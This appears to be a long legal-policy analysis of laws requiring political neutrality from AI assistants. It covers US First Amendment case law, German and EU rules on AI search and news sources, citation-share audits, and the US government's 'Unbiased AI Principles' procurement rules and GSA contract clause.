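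A developer that deliberately builds an assistant to argue for photo ID has the strongest claim to be expressing itself, yet it is also the developer that most people would want a neutrality law to stop. An accidental lean may be easier to regulate, but a developer could hardly correct it without making the kind of editorial choice that *Moody* protects, and the government would then be dictating that choice.

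Thayer draws a different conclusion from Kagan's footnote. He thinks assistants may have weaker protection when they work more like tools than speakers, because they mainly respond to what users type. But the footnote left open the status of algorithms that respond *only* to users. Most assistants also follow their developers' instructions about what to refuse and how to handle politics. If Hinkle is right about mixed curation, the First Amendment should apply to them, though his case concerned feeds and does not settle the question for assistants.

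Another argument rests on the reader's rights, so it doesn't require identifying a speaker. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), by Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, suggests that developers' rights might protect what a model writes, but puts more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak. Barthold also considers the right to receive information the stronger argument. His examples include *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which a federal law held up a copy of the *Peking Review* until the addressee returned a postcard saying he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened the reader's rights.

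*Lamont* supports Barthold's argument because foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights of their own, as Barrett noted in *Moody*. The Americans who wanted to read the *Peking Review* had rights even if its publisher did not. The same reasoning could protect the users of an assistant made in China. But people wrote the magazine, so the case does not prove that readers have a right to text without an author.

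The reader's right is less useful against a law that makes answers longer. The postal rule obstructed a reader's access to a magazine, whereas a neutrality law might require an assistant to add the finding on fraud to an answer that reported only the finding on turnout, which would give the reader more information. *Red Lion* used the public's interest in hearing several views to justify regulating broadcasters. Barthold thinks that decision was a mistake, but his argument from readers' rights would still be stronger against a law that stopped someone from getting a one-sided speech they had asked for, because the user would lose something they wanted to read and perhaps deliver.

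Peter Salib rejects both routes in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that when a model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no such rights, and its developer has built a system that can say almost anything and does not know what the system will say next. Salib accepts that regulating outputs can affect what people read and say, but he favours less demanding review of such laws. His argument is most convincing when a model's lean is accidental, and less so when a developer has written instructions on how to discuss voter ID, because that developer knows roughly what its assistant will say on the subject.

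### What the *Garcia* case settled

People on both sides cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but its significance is easy to overstate. Character Technologies runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. One of its users, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after exchanging messages with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued for wrongful death and negligence, among other claims. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that holding it liable would violate its users' First Amendment rights.

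According to Thayer, Judge Anne Conway wrote in 2025 that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and relied on Barrett's doubts about handing decisions to AI. Barthold quotes her as saying that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. She left open whether the output is speech, declining to decide for the company at an early stage on the arguments it had given her. Another developer might give a better explanation.

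The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the trial judge's reasoning, and her preliminary view doesn't bind other courts. The case was also about a company's responsibility for a child's death. A judge could let that claim go ahead and still refuse to let a state rewrite an assistant's answers about elections.

### How a neutrality mandate would probably fare

If an assistant's answers are speech, a court has to decide how strong a reason the government needs to regulate them. American courts use several levels of scrutiny. A content-based law, which applies to speech because of its subject or message, usually gets strict scrutiny. The government must have a compelling interest and pursue it in the least restrictive way available, and most laws fail this test. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing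 speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Some laws face easier tests. Laws that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products can get milder review under *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, if the disclosure is not unduly burdensome. A law that does not affect speech generally needs only a rational basis, which nearly every law has.

The choice of test can decide a case. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a different law, which bans social media accounts for children under 14 and requires parents' consent at 14 and 15. The judges thought the law was probably content-neutral because it applies to platforms that combine algorithms with addictive features, whatever opinions children would find there (White, 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law that targets...*). The court expected the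 law to survive because protecting minors from social media addiction is an important interest and the law did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

If Congress forbade AI assistants to favour one side of a contested political question, an official enforcing the rule would have to read an answer about photo ID for voters and decide whether it was fair to both sides. The rule would depend on the subject and content of the answer, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

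A neutrality law would probably fail even under intermediate scrutiny. The first section suggested that a rule requiring every developer to present both sides is not really viewpoint discrimination, so a court would need another reason to strike it down. The Supreme Court gave one in *Moody*. It did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because Texas's goal of improving the balance of private speech could not justify overriding the platforms' choices under either test.

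Neutral wording might not do much to protect an AI neutrality law. Judge Hinkle relied on the Florida governor's signing statement and legislators' remarks to find that SB 7072 was viewpoint-based, designed to curb the platforms' supposed liberal bias. A member of Congress who promised to make chatbots stop favouring Democrats would give a court similar evidence, even if the statute mentioned neither party.

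Vagueness would be another problem. "Favour" is at least as hard to define as "consistent", and somebody would also have to decide which questions are contested. Sunstein suggests that even a law forbidding AI to produce unprotected speech might be too vague, because the case law on what the First Amendment protects is so complicated. A ban on taking sides would give developers even less guidance.

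Congress could look for a different purpose, as it did for cable television, such as saving local newspapers whose readers now get the news from AI summaries. That could justify requiring assistants to link to local papers, but not requiring an answer to be fair to both sides of the photo ID debate. Preventing false advertising is another legitimate purpose, and Sunstein notes that the First Amendment does not protect false commercial advertising, whether a person or a machine writes it. But that purpose would not cover the two sample answers on photo ID, which were accurate and were not advertisements.

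Even Thayer, who wants the courts to give chatbots less protection, advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions and instead require user accounts, age checks, parental oversight and transparency. He may well be right that courts would apply intermediate scrutiny to an age check covering all chatbots, but his argument offers little support for a law about how chatbots discuss politics. A general neutrality mandate would probably survive only if courts accepted something like Salib's position, and even then users could argue that the mandate burdened their reading and speaking. A government buying an assistant for its own staff would have more freedom to require neutrality.

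### Why there is nothing to carry

Each must-carry case involved a speaker or message that already existed: a television station that wanted a channel, a group that wanted to march, or a post that its author wanted people to see. A judge could order the distributor to carry it and later check whether the distributor had obeyed. But an assistant that leaves out the strongest argument against photo ID has not excluded any particular text. The argument could be worded in many ways, and no one has a right to have their version included in the answer.

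Lawmakers could create something for assistants to carry by letting the campaigns for and against Nevada's voter ID amendment each submit a short statement, and requiring assistants to attach both to any answer about voter ID. Compliance would be easy to check. But this is nearly the right of reply that the Court rejected in *Tornillo*, and a panel of compulsory links under the answer would resemble the insert in the Californian billing envelope. Officials would also have to decide who speaks for each side, which is easy for a ballot measure with registered campaigns but unworkable for most political questions.

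Another approach would be to protect the people who make requests instead of the material in the answers. HB 20 forbids platforms to treat users differently because of their viewpoints. A similar rule for assistants would require them to give equally good help with mirrored requests from opposite sides. An assistant that wrote a speech for the photo ID campaign would have to write an equally good one for the campaign's opponents if they asked.

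A symmetry rule suits an assistant better than a must-carry rule does, but it would compel speech more intrusively. A cable operator forced to carry a station it dislikes does not have to make the programmes, whereas a developer's product would have to compose the unwelcome speech. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites expressing a message she disagreed with. If an assistant's text is its developer's expression, a developer with a political mission could rely on that case.

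A developer that has promised to treat all sides alike would have a weaker First Amendment objection. The shopping mall owner lost partly because he was not expressing anything and had not even objected to what the leaflets said. A company that already tells its assistant to write speeches for both campaigns could not easily claim that a symmetry rule changes its message. It might still object to officials grading the speeches, and under *Hurley* a speaker does not need one clear message to be protected.

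HB 20's ban on making posts less visible is the hardest part of the law to apply to an AI assistant. In a social media feed, chronological order shows roughly where a post would appear if the platform hadn't intervened. A language model has no such baseline. Post-training makes some sentences more likely and others less likely, so a regulator could say that the developer had suppressed an argument against photo ID only by comparing the finished assistant with another version of the model. The version from before post-training isn't a neutral comparison, because it has leanings of its own.

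Complying with Florida's ban on ranking would be as impossible for an AI assistant as it is for a social media feed, because an answer that presents both sides has to put one of them first.

The duty to explain removals fits an AI assistant poorly. The Eleventh Circuit thought explaining millions of decisions a day would overburden platforms, while the Fifth Circuit thought they could expand their existing complaints systems. The burden would be lighter for an assistant, which can write an explanation in seconds. But when it leaves out an argument, there is no author to notify, and the reason it gives may not reflect what happened inside the model.

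Florida's requirement that platforms publish their standards would be much easier to adapt. The Eleventh Circuit thought that this requirement and the duties to announce changes and disclose view counts were probably constitutional, although the Supreme Court later set aside its whole ruling. A developer could publish the instructions it gives its assistant about political questions. Someone who got a one-sided answer on photo ID could then check whether the developer had told the assistant to answer that way, if the instructions were specific enough to cover the subject.

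## European rules on fair treatment of news sources

German law already requires large search engines and social networks to publish the criteria they use to select and rank news. It also forbids them from systematically disadvantaging a news publisher without good reason. Both duties come from the Interstate Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*), an agreement among Germany's 16 states, which are responsible for media law. Like the American must-carry laws, these duties protect the people who supply material, but they do not entitle a publisher to a place in any particular set of results.

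### What the German treaty requires

The duties are in sections 93 and 94 of the treaty and apply to "media intermediaries". *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion for the German media authorities, explains that these are online services that gather, select and present other people's journalism without combining it into a package of their own. Search engines, social networks and news aggregators normally qualify, even if journalism is only a small part of what they show. The two sections do not apply to services that average fewer than a million users a month in Germany or that specialise in goods or services.

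Under section 93, an intermediary must disclose its main criteria for selecting and presenting content, how much weight each one has, and how its algorithms work. The information must be easy to find and always available.

Section 94 of the *MStV* bans discrimination against journalistic offerings whose visibility depends heavily on the intermediary. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria, without an objective reason, to help or harm a particular publisher. It also discriminates if the criteria themselves unfairly and systematically hinder some publishers.

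If a search engine's published criteria were relevance and date, but it always moved one conservative newspaper's articles on photo ID to the third page, that would be discrimination of the first kind. If it openly ranked newspapers by how much they paid for advertising, it would be following its criteria, but poorer newspapers could object to the criteria themselves. A single missing article would not be enough in either case, because the treaty requires a systematic disadvantage. Oster and Busch give the example of a search engine that systematically under-represents certain journalism, by plan, because of its politics.

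Only the affected publisher can complain, although the media authority may act on its own initiative in obvious cases. A reader who suspects that a search engine is hiding one side of the photo ID debate cannot complain, and neither can a campaign group whose pages have disappeared from its results, unless the group also publishes journalism.

### Links and text in an AI answer

An AI search service that answers "Should voters have to show photo ID?" usually returns text and links. Oster and Busch treat the text as the company's own content in most cases, because the model condenses, rewords and mixes what it retrieves. The linked pages are other people's content. Sections 93 and 94 deal with the presentation of other people's journalism, so they mostly cover the links and not the text.

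Oster and Busch would also exclude some links from section 94's ban on discrimination. In their view, the ban covers links offered as further reading, because the company is then acting as an intermediary. A link that supports a specific statement is part of the company's own text, like a footnote in an essay, and the company may choose it freely. They think most links are probably further reading. That is debatable, since assistants often attach links to individual sentences. It would also be odd if a company could avoid the ban by moving its links from the bottom of an answer into the middle.

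German regulators seem to take a broader view. According to heise online's *AI Overviews*, two state media authorities opened proceedings against Google and the AI search company Perplexity in January 2026. On July 14 the ZAK, a joint commission of the 14 state media authorities, concluded that media law covers both Perplexity and AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Medienaufsicht*, the ZAK considers the companies content providers for their answers. The commission also considers them intermediaries when they add links as "sources" or further reading, so they must meet the treaty's duties on diversity.

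The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* described this as the first time German regulators had applied the treaty to AI search. Digital Policy Alert's *Commission on Licensing and Supervision issued decision finding German media law applicable* (2026) lists the Google decision as in force, but the companies could appeal. The decisions did not cover ChatGPT. The ZAK's chairman, Thorsten Schmiege, has said that regulators must decide case by case whether to apply the rules for intermediaries or those for content providers, depending on how a service uses AI (Politik & Kultur's *Auch die KI hat ihre Grenzen*).

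The ZAK also objected that the prominence of Google's summaries makes the ordinary list of links harder to find. This is different from objecting that Google favours one newspaper over another. If AI Overviews halved the number of visitors each newspaper gets from Google, all of them would be worse off, but each would still have the same share of those visitors.

Content providers are liable for what they publish. In May 2026 a regional court in Munich held Google responsible for faulty AI answers in a case brought by two publishing companies (*Landgericht* (2026)). Germany's highest civil court had earlier ruled that Google generally has to check autocomplete suggestions only after learning that one violates somebody's rights. The Munich court declined to apply this more lenient rule to AI Overviews.

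Neither of the first section's sample answers on photo ID would create liability of this kind, because both were accurate. Even a false answer is often lawful. Oster and Busch point out that German law has no general rule requiring content providers to tell the truth, and give the example of an AI search engine that invents information shortly before a federal election. In their view, the rules on journalistic care do not apply either, because text that no human editor has checked is not journalism.

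Oster and Busch think this is backwards, because an algorithm produces the text but the duties for algorithms do not apply to it. They want the states to create a separate legal category for AI search. Companies would have to name and link their sources, and could not discriminate against journalistic content when generating an answer. They would also have to make especially trustworthy providers, such as public broadcasters, easy to find. This last proposal could conflict with neutrality, because a newspaper that campaigns against public broadcasting could reasonably call it favouritism. taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (September 2026) reported that the states were planning a new media treaty to regulate AI information services.

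### The Media Freedom Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 18 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) protects news publishers on "very large online platforms", such as Facebook and YouTube. A publisher can declare to the platform that it is editorially independent, answers to a regulator or a recognised press code, and does not publish AI-generated content without human review. If the platform then wants to suspend the publisher's service or make its content less visible for breaking the platform's terms, it must first explain why and normally give the publisher 24 hours to reply. Exceptions include measures against illegal content.

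Article 18 probably does not help a newspaper that ChatGPT leaves out of its answers, because the article applies only to platforms and the EU has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. Even if it applied, it would fit badly, because an assistant that omits a news story on photo ID has not suspended anyone or enforced its terms of service. Asking every publisher for a reply before omitting its work would be unworkable, since each answer omits nearly everything ever published.

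The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT became a "very large online search engine" on August 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the designation concerns ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU.

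Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the EU's designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational function. If so, the law could treat two similar answers on photo ID differently because ChatGPT searched the web for one and wrote the other from what it learned in training, a difference the user might not notice.

The DSA's transparency rules concern recommender systems, which select and rank what people see. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options for changing them. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that does not use profiling. With that option, a person who has often asked for conservative arguments could get links on photo ID that do not depend on that history,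 though the links might still be one-sided for other reasons.

The drafting leaves some doubt about whether search engines have these duties. Article 27 mentions only platforms, the DSA defines a recommender system as something a platform uses, and Article 38 builds on both. Oster and Busch attribute this to careless editing after lawmakers added search engines late in the negotiations. They conclude that Article 38 covers very large search engines anyway.

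The duties on systemic risk are broader. Under Article 34, a very large search engine must assess how its service could harm elections, public debate and fundamental rights, including media pluralism. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds, for instance by changing its algorithms. OpenAI might therefore have to examine whether ChatGPT's search consistently ignores part of the press before an election. But these duties apply to the service as a whole, and no one could use them to demand a different answer about photo ID.

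Before the designation, Oster and Busch doubted that the DSA normally covers AI answers, because the companies write them and the law is about passing on other people's information. They also saw good arguments for including AI search, such as the gap in protection that excluding it would leave. The Commission has now included it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

### Measuring source discrimination

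None of these laws contains a formula for source discrimination, but a regulator could measure it by counting citations. The regulator would ask the assistant a fixed set of news questions, repeating each one many times from new accounts, and record which news outlets the answers link to. An outlet's source share, *s*, is its fraction of all the assistant's citations to news outlets. The regulator would compare this with *b*, the share the outlet would have under some baseline. The ratio *s*/*b* is above 1 when the assistant cites the outlet more than the baseline predicts and below 1 when it cites the outlet less.

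The regulator would first have to decide whether to credit the newspapers or the news agency when three newspapers print the same agency story. It should also count links offered as further reading separately from links that support a sentence, in case a court accepts Oster and Busch's distinction between the two.

The choice of baseline matters much more. In this invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions about voting rules, including the one about photo ID, and cites three newspapers a total of 200 times.

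| Invented newspaper | Share of the assistant's citations | Share of top search results | Share of audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ledger* | 50% | 65% | 30% |
| *Courier* | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| *Herald* | 20% | 20% | 25% |

The assistant cites the *Courier* twice as often as its share of search results would predict (30/15 = 2), but only about two thirds as often as its audience share would predict (30/45 ≈ 0.67). For the *Ledger*, the ratio is about 0.77 against search results and 1.67 against audience share. Each newspaper could therefore hire an expert to testify, using correct arithmetic, that the assistant discriminates against it.

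More data would not resolve the disagreement. If the 200 citations were independent, the *Courier*'s share would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is too small to reach either 15% or 45%. (The real margin is probably larger, because citations within one answer tend to go together.)

All the obvious baselines have weaknesses. Search rankings may themselves be slanted, and comparing AI Overviews with Google's own ranking would only show whether Google is consistent. Audience share favours big newspapers, so a small one that had done the best reporting on voter ID would seem to get too many citations. Relevance is closest to what a reader wants, but someone has to judge it. If a panel decided that the *Courier* had published 30% of the articles that answered the questions, its ratio would be 1 and it would have no grounds for complaint.

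Section 94 suggests using the company's published criteria as the baseline. An auditor would work out which outlets the assistant should have cited under those criteria and look for systematic differences from the outlets it did cite. A regulator would then not have to decide how much attention each newspaper deserves. But this works only if the criteria are specific. A company that promised "relevant, high-quality sources" could defend almost any selection. The auditor would also need another method to decide whether the criteria were unfair.

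### What audits have found

The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, used a similar method in *AI's Got News for You* (2026). It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews 100 news questions and analysed more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT cited the *Guardian* in nearly six out of ten answers and never cited the BBC.

The BBC's result would look like extreme discrimination if measured against audience share, since the BBC has the largest news audience in Britain. But the BBC had blocked OpenAI's software from its pages, which would probably count as an objective reason under a rule like section 94. The *Guardian*'s result is harder to interpret, because its licensing agreement with OpenAI may have increased its citations, but so may the fact that its articles are free to read. An auditor could learn more by comparing a newspaper's citations before and after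 it signed such an agreement.

Kai-Cheng Yang's *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) used a much larger sample of over 366,000 citations, taken from answers by OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models to questions users chose themselves. Only 9% of the citations were to news sources, and these were concentrated on a few outlets and leaned clearly to the left, although the models rarely cited outlets with low credibility. The lean is good evidence of what users saw but weaker evidence of discrimination, because it could also reflect the questions people asked or the articles available to the models.

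Source shares also cannot show whether an answer's arguments are balanced, since the first section's two sample answers relied on the same study. An outside auditor cannot see which articles the assistant retrieved but left out, although those would be the best evidence that it had passed over a publisher. The DSA may help, because Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from very large search engines to study systemic risks. A researcher could ask OpenAI for the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for a set of questions on voter ID and compare them with the pages it cited.

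## The US government's rules for the AI it buys

The US government's most direct demand for neutral AI applies to the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319; Trump, 2025) allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

The order binds only agencies, so a company that ignores it can still sell its assistant to everyone else. Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market, though a later order, Executive Order 14365, used consumer law to reach that market. The first order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce in court. A taxpayer who thinks a federal chatbot is slanted cannot sue under it, and neither can a vendor who thinks an agency has misread the principles, although the vendor might still sue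 over its contract.

Trump left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which sent agencies instructions in December 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, then drafted wording for the contracts.

### What the two principles require

Truth-seeking applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must be truthful, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model that made up a figure for fraudulent votes would breach this principle whatever its developer intended.

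The order sets out ideological neutrality in two sentences. The first requires the model to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas ..." (diversity, equity and inclusion). Under the second, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

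The order does not define "manipulate" or "ideological dogma". Manipulating a response presumably means changing it from what it would otherwise have been. That raises the same problem as the Texas law's ban on making posts less visible, because a language model has no unaltered answer to compare with.

The second sentence avoids this problem because it depends on what the developer intended. Suppose two assistants both give the second sample answer on photo ID, the one that makes ID laws look useless. One developer told its assistant to stress the case against ID laws. The other never thought about the subject, and its assistant learned the slant from web pages. Only the first developer has intentionally encoded a judgment. An agency could not tell from the answers alone which assistant complied. It would need to see each developer's instructions to its assistant, its guidelines for human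 raters and perhaps its emails.

Judging developers by their intentions means they don't have to remove every slant that a model picks up from its training data. But an accidental slant in a briefing on photo ID misinforms a civil servant just as badly as a deliberate one. The intent test may also discourage developers from looking for slant. If a company finds that its assistant leans against ID laws and releases it anyway, an official could call the slant intentional, so the company would be safer if it had never checked.

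Intentions can also be hard to classify. One of the order's examples of bad AI is a model that changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, the Pope and Vikings in pictures. Google's Gemini assistant produced pictures like these in early 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. It intended the tuning but not these results. An official would have to decide whether the tuning was an ideological judgment or an ordinary attempt to make a product that suited users around the world.

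### Judgments the user asked for or can see

The exception for prompted judgments is easy to defend. A speechwriter who asks for the case against photo ID wants a one-sided text, and the assistant can write one without breaching the second sentence. British broadcasters have to balance a strongly personal programme with other views somewhere, but the order would not require the assistant to offer the opposing speech.

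The exception for judgments that are "readily accessible" could turn the whole principle into a duty to disclose. Trump told OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and he described the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". On this reading, a company could sell an agency an assistant with standing instructions to argue for photo ID, as long as users could easily find those instructions. An official might still object that such an assistant is not a neutral tool, because the first sentence of the principle has no exception, but the order's description of the principle supports the more lenient reading.

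Under the order, however, the disclosure has to reach the end user, who in a federal office is the employee typing the question. That employee could readily access a system prompt linked beside every answer, but not one filed only with the contracting officer.

### What a vendor has to supply

OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued the instructions to agencies on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04 (Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*). They cover any language model an agency buys, except in national security systems, where Vought only encouraged agencies to follow them. They do not cover AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. The memorandum repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI".

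Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate the principles

Large developers already publish most of this. None of the first three items has to mention politics, so a vendor could meet the minimum without disclosing how its assistant handles photo ID.

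An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, and Vought suggested that serving the public might be such a use. The agency could ask for the system prompt, especially any instructions on questions where the information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". The system prompt would probably be the most useful document on photo ID, because it could show whether the developer had told the assistant to take a side on the parts of the question that evidence can't settle.

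The agency could also request the results of the vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them. Vought's example is a test with pairs of prompts that make mirrored requests from opposite sides of a political topic, so that the tester can compare the answers. The vendor would be reporting on its own product, using topics and scoring rules it might have chosen itself. Other optional items include the kinds of output the vendor's filters block, any changes a reseller has made, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. An agency could therefore ask whether a developer had altered its assistant to satisfy the German media authorities.

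Vought allowed agencies to adapt these requests to the product. He noted that truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Resellers may also have less information to give, because they depend on the developer's cooperation.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a way for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. Like the complaints procedure under the Fairness Doctrine, this will miss much of the slant that comes from leaving things out, because staff are more likely to report answers that lecture them.

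Under the order, a vendor must get a reasonable time to fix a problem before an agency can terminate its contract, so one bad answer is not enough to end it. If the agency then terminates, the vendor pays for removing the system. Vought told agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment" so that they could terminate for default if a vendor refused to correct an identified breach.

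It is less clear what a vendor would have to do to fix slanted answers. Because an assistant's answers vary, the vendor could make slanted ones rarer but could hardly promise to eliminate them, and the memorandum does not set an acceptable rate.

M-26-04 expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date. If nobody extends or replaces the memorandum, agencies will still have to buy only models that follow the principles, but they will no longer have its instructions on what to ask vendors.

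### GSA's contract clause

GSA published its first draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles. The draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma and left out the order's exception for judgments that users had prompted or could readily see.

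It also prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the contractor's own discretionary policies. That would have stopped assistants from declining political questions, which is the easiest way to look neutral. But taken literally, this rule was hard to reconcile with the one against contractors intentionally encoding partisan judgments in outputs. If a federal employee asked for a speech against photo ID, the assistant could not refuse on policy grounds, but writing the speech might break the other rule. GSA presumably did not mean to ban speechwriting, and a contractor could have argued that the judgment was the employee's. The order's exception would have made that argument unnecessary.

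The March draft let the government test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chose. GSA would not have had to reveal the questions or the scoring method. It could suspend a system until the contractor had dealt with any problems. The draft also gave contractors no set period to correct a breach before termination, although the order calls for one.

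GSA could have published its marking criteria and still kept the questions secret. There is a case for keeping the questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its assistant to do well on those and nothing else. But without the criteria, a contractor under the March draft might not have known whether an answer on photo ID would lose marks for mentioning race, citing only one study or taking a side.

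GSA revised the clause on June 17. The lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) noted in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the new draft no longer mentioned diversity policies or banned refusals. But it was stricter in one way, because contractors now had to "ensure" that a model followed the principles, not just make commercial efforts. The draft also listed ways ideological content could get into a model, including training data selection, retrieval and system prompts. Listing training data could have made contractors responsible for more of the accidental lean that the order's intent test seems to excuse, since someone always chooses the data, even if only for its quantity.

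The revision gave contractors more protection in a dispute. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a contractor would owe the cost of removing the system only if it failed to fix a breach after receiving specific written notice. The government would also have to disclose enough for the contractor to understand the decision. Pullin and colleagues explained that the benchmarks could stay secret until the government cited bias as its reason for acting against a contractor.

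GSA received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, many of them critical (Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, which sells the government software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the clause, calling it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything another company's model does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, wrote that companies in such roles cannot "guarantee model neutrality". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts.

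These companies wanted fewer obligations, but their concern about resellers was reasonable. The order's ban on encoding judgments applies to developers, while a contract binds whoever signs it, including a reseller. A reseller may not know why a model's answers lean against ID laws, and it cannot retrain the model.

### What happened after August

GSA dropped most of the neutrality requirement. On September 28 it announced the final version as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its purchasing regulations before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments.

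| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Commercial efforts to ensure both principles | Ensure both principles | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Names diversity policies as a dogma | Yes | No | No |
| Government may run its own tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government may suspend use | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
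| Limit on the contractor's bill for removing the system | "Reasonable" costs | A percentage set by the contracting officer | 25% of the affected order |

The final clause keeps a weaker form of the truth-seeking requirement. A contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Neutrality is no longer a stated duty, but the government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content". A contractor could therefore do badly on a test for content that the clause does not prohibit. The government can also suspend the model at any time, so it would not have to prove a breach first.

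The reactions reported in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) were mostly relief. The title quotes Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, who said the changes showed how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to exclude vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought even "objectivity" left officials some room to pressure a vendor, though less than the earlier drafts had.

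Under the executive order, agencies must still include terms requiring compliance with the principles in every contract for a language model. GSA's clause lets the government ask for documents and testing methods connected to the principles, but it no longer lists the principles. This may not satisfy the order, in which case agencies would have to add their own terms. Formal rulemaking is still to come, so the wording could change again. The law firm Wiley reported in its October alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, that GSA planned to add the clause in November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products.

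No agency appears to have ended a contract for breach of the Unbiased AI Principles, although one might do so without publicising its reasons. The government's best-known break with an AI company had a different legal basis. The Pentagon removed Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September 2026 on a broad reading of a supply-chain security statute (Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*). The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and it involved no accusation that Claude gave slanted answers.

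### Naming the wrong ideas while asking for neutrality

The executive order requires neutrality but singles out one side's ideas. It calls DEI one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies. All three of its examples of bad AI involve race or gender, and in each the model errs in a direction that conservatives complain about. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

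The order's definition of DEI is also broad. It covers the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, which the truth-seeking principle would forbid anyway, but it also covers the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers use and argue about these concepts. If an employee asked why some groups of Americans are less likely to have photo ID, an accurate summary of the research might have to mention one of them. The truth-seeking principle would then favour including a concept that the order treats as a sign of ideology.

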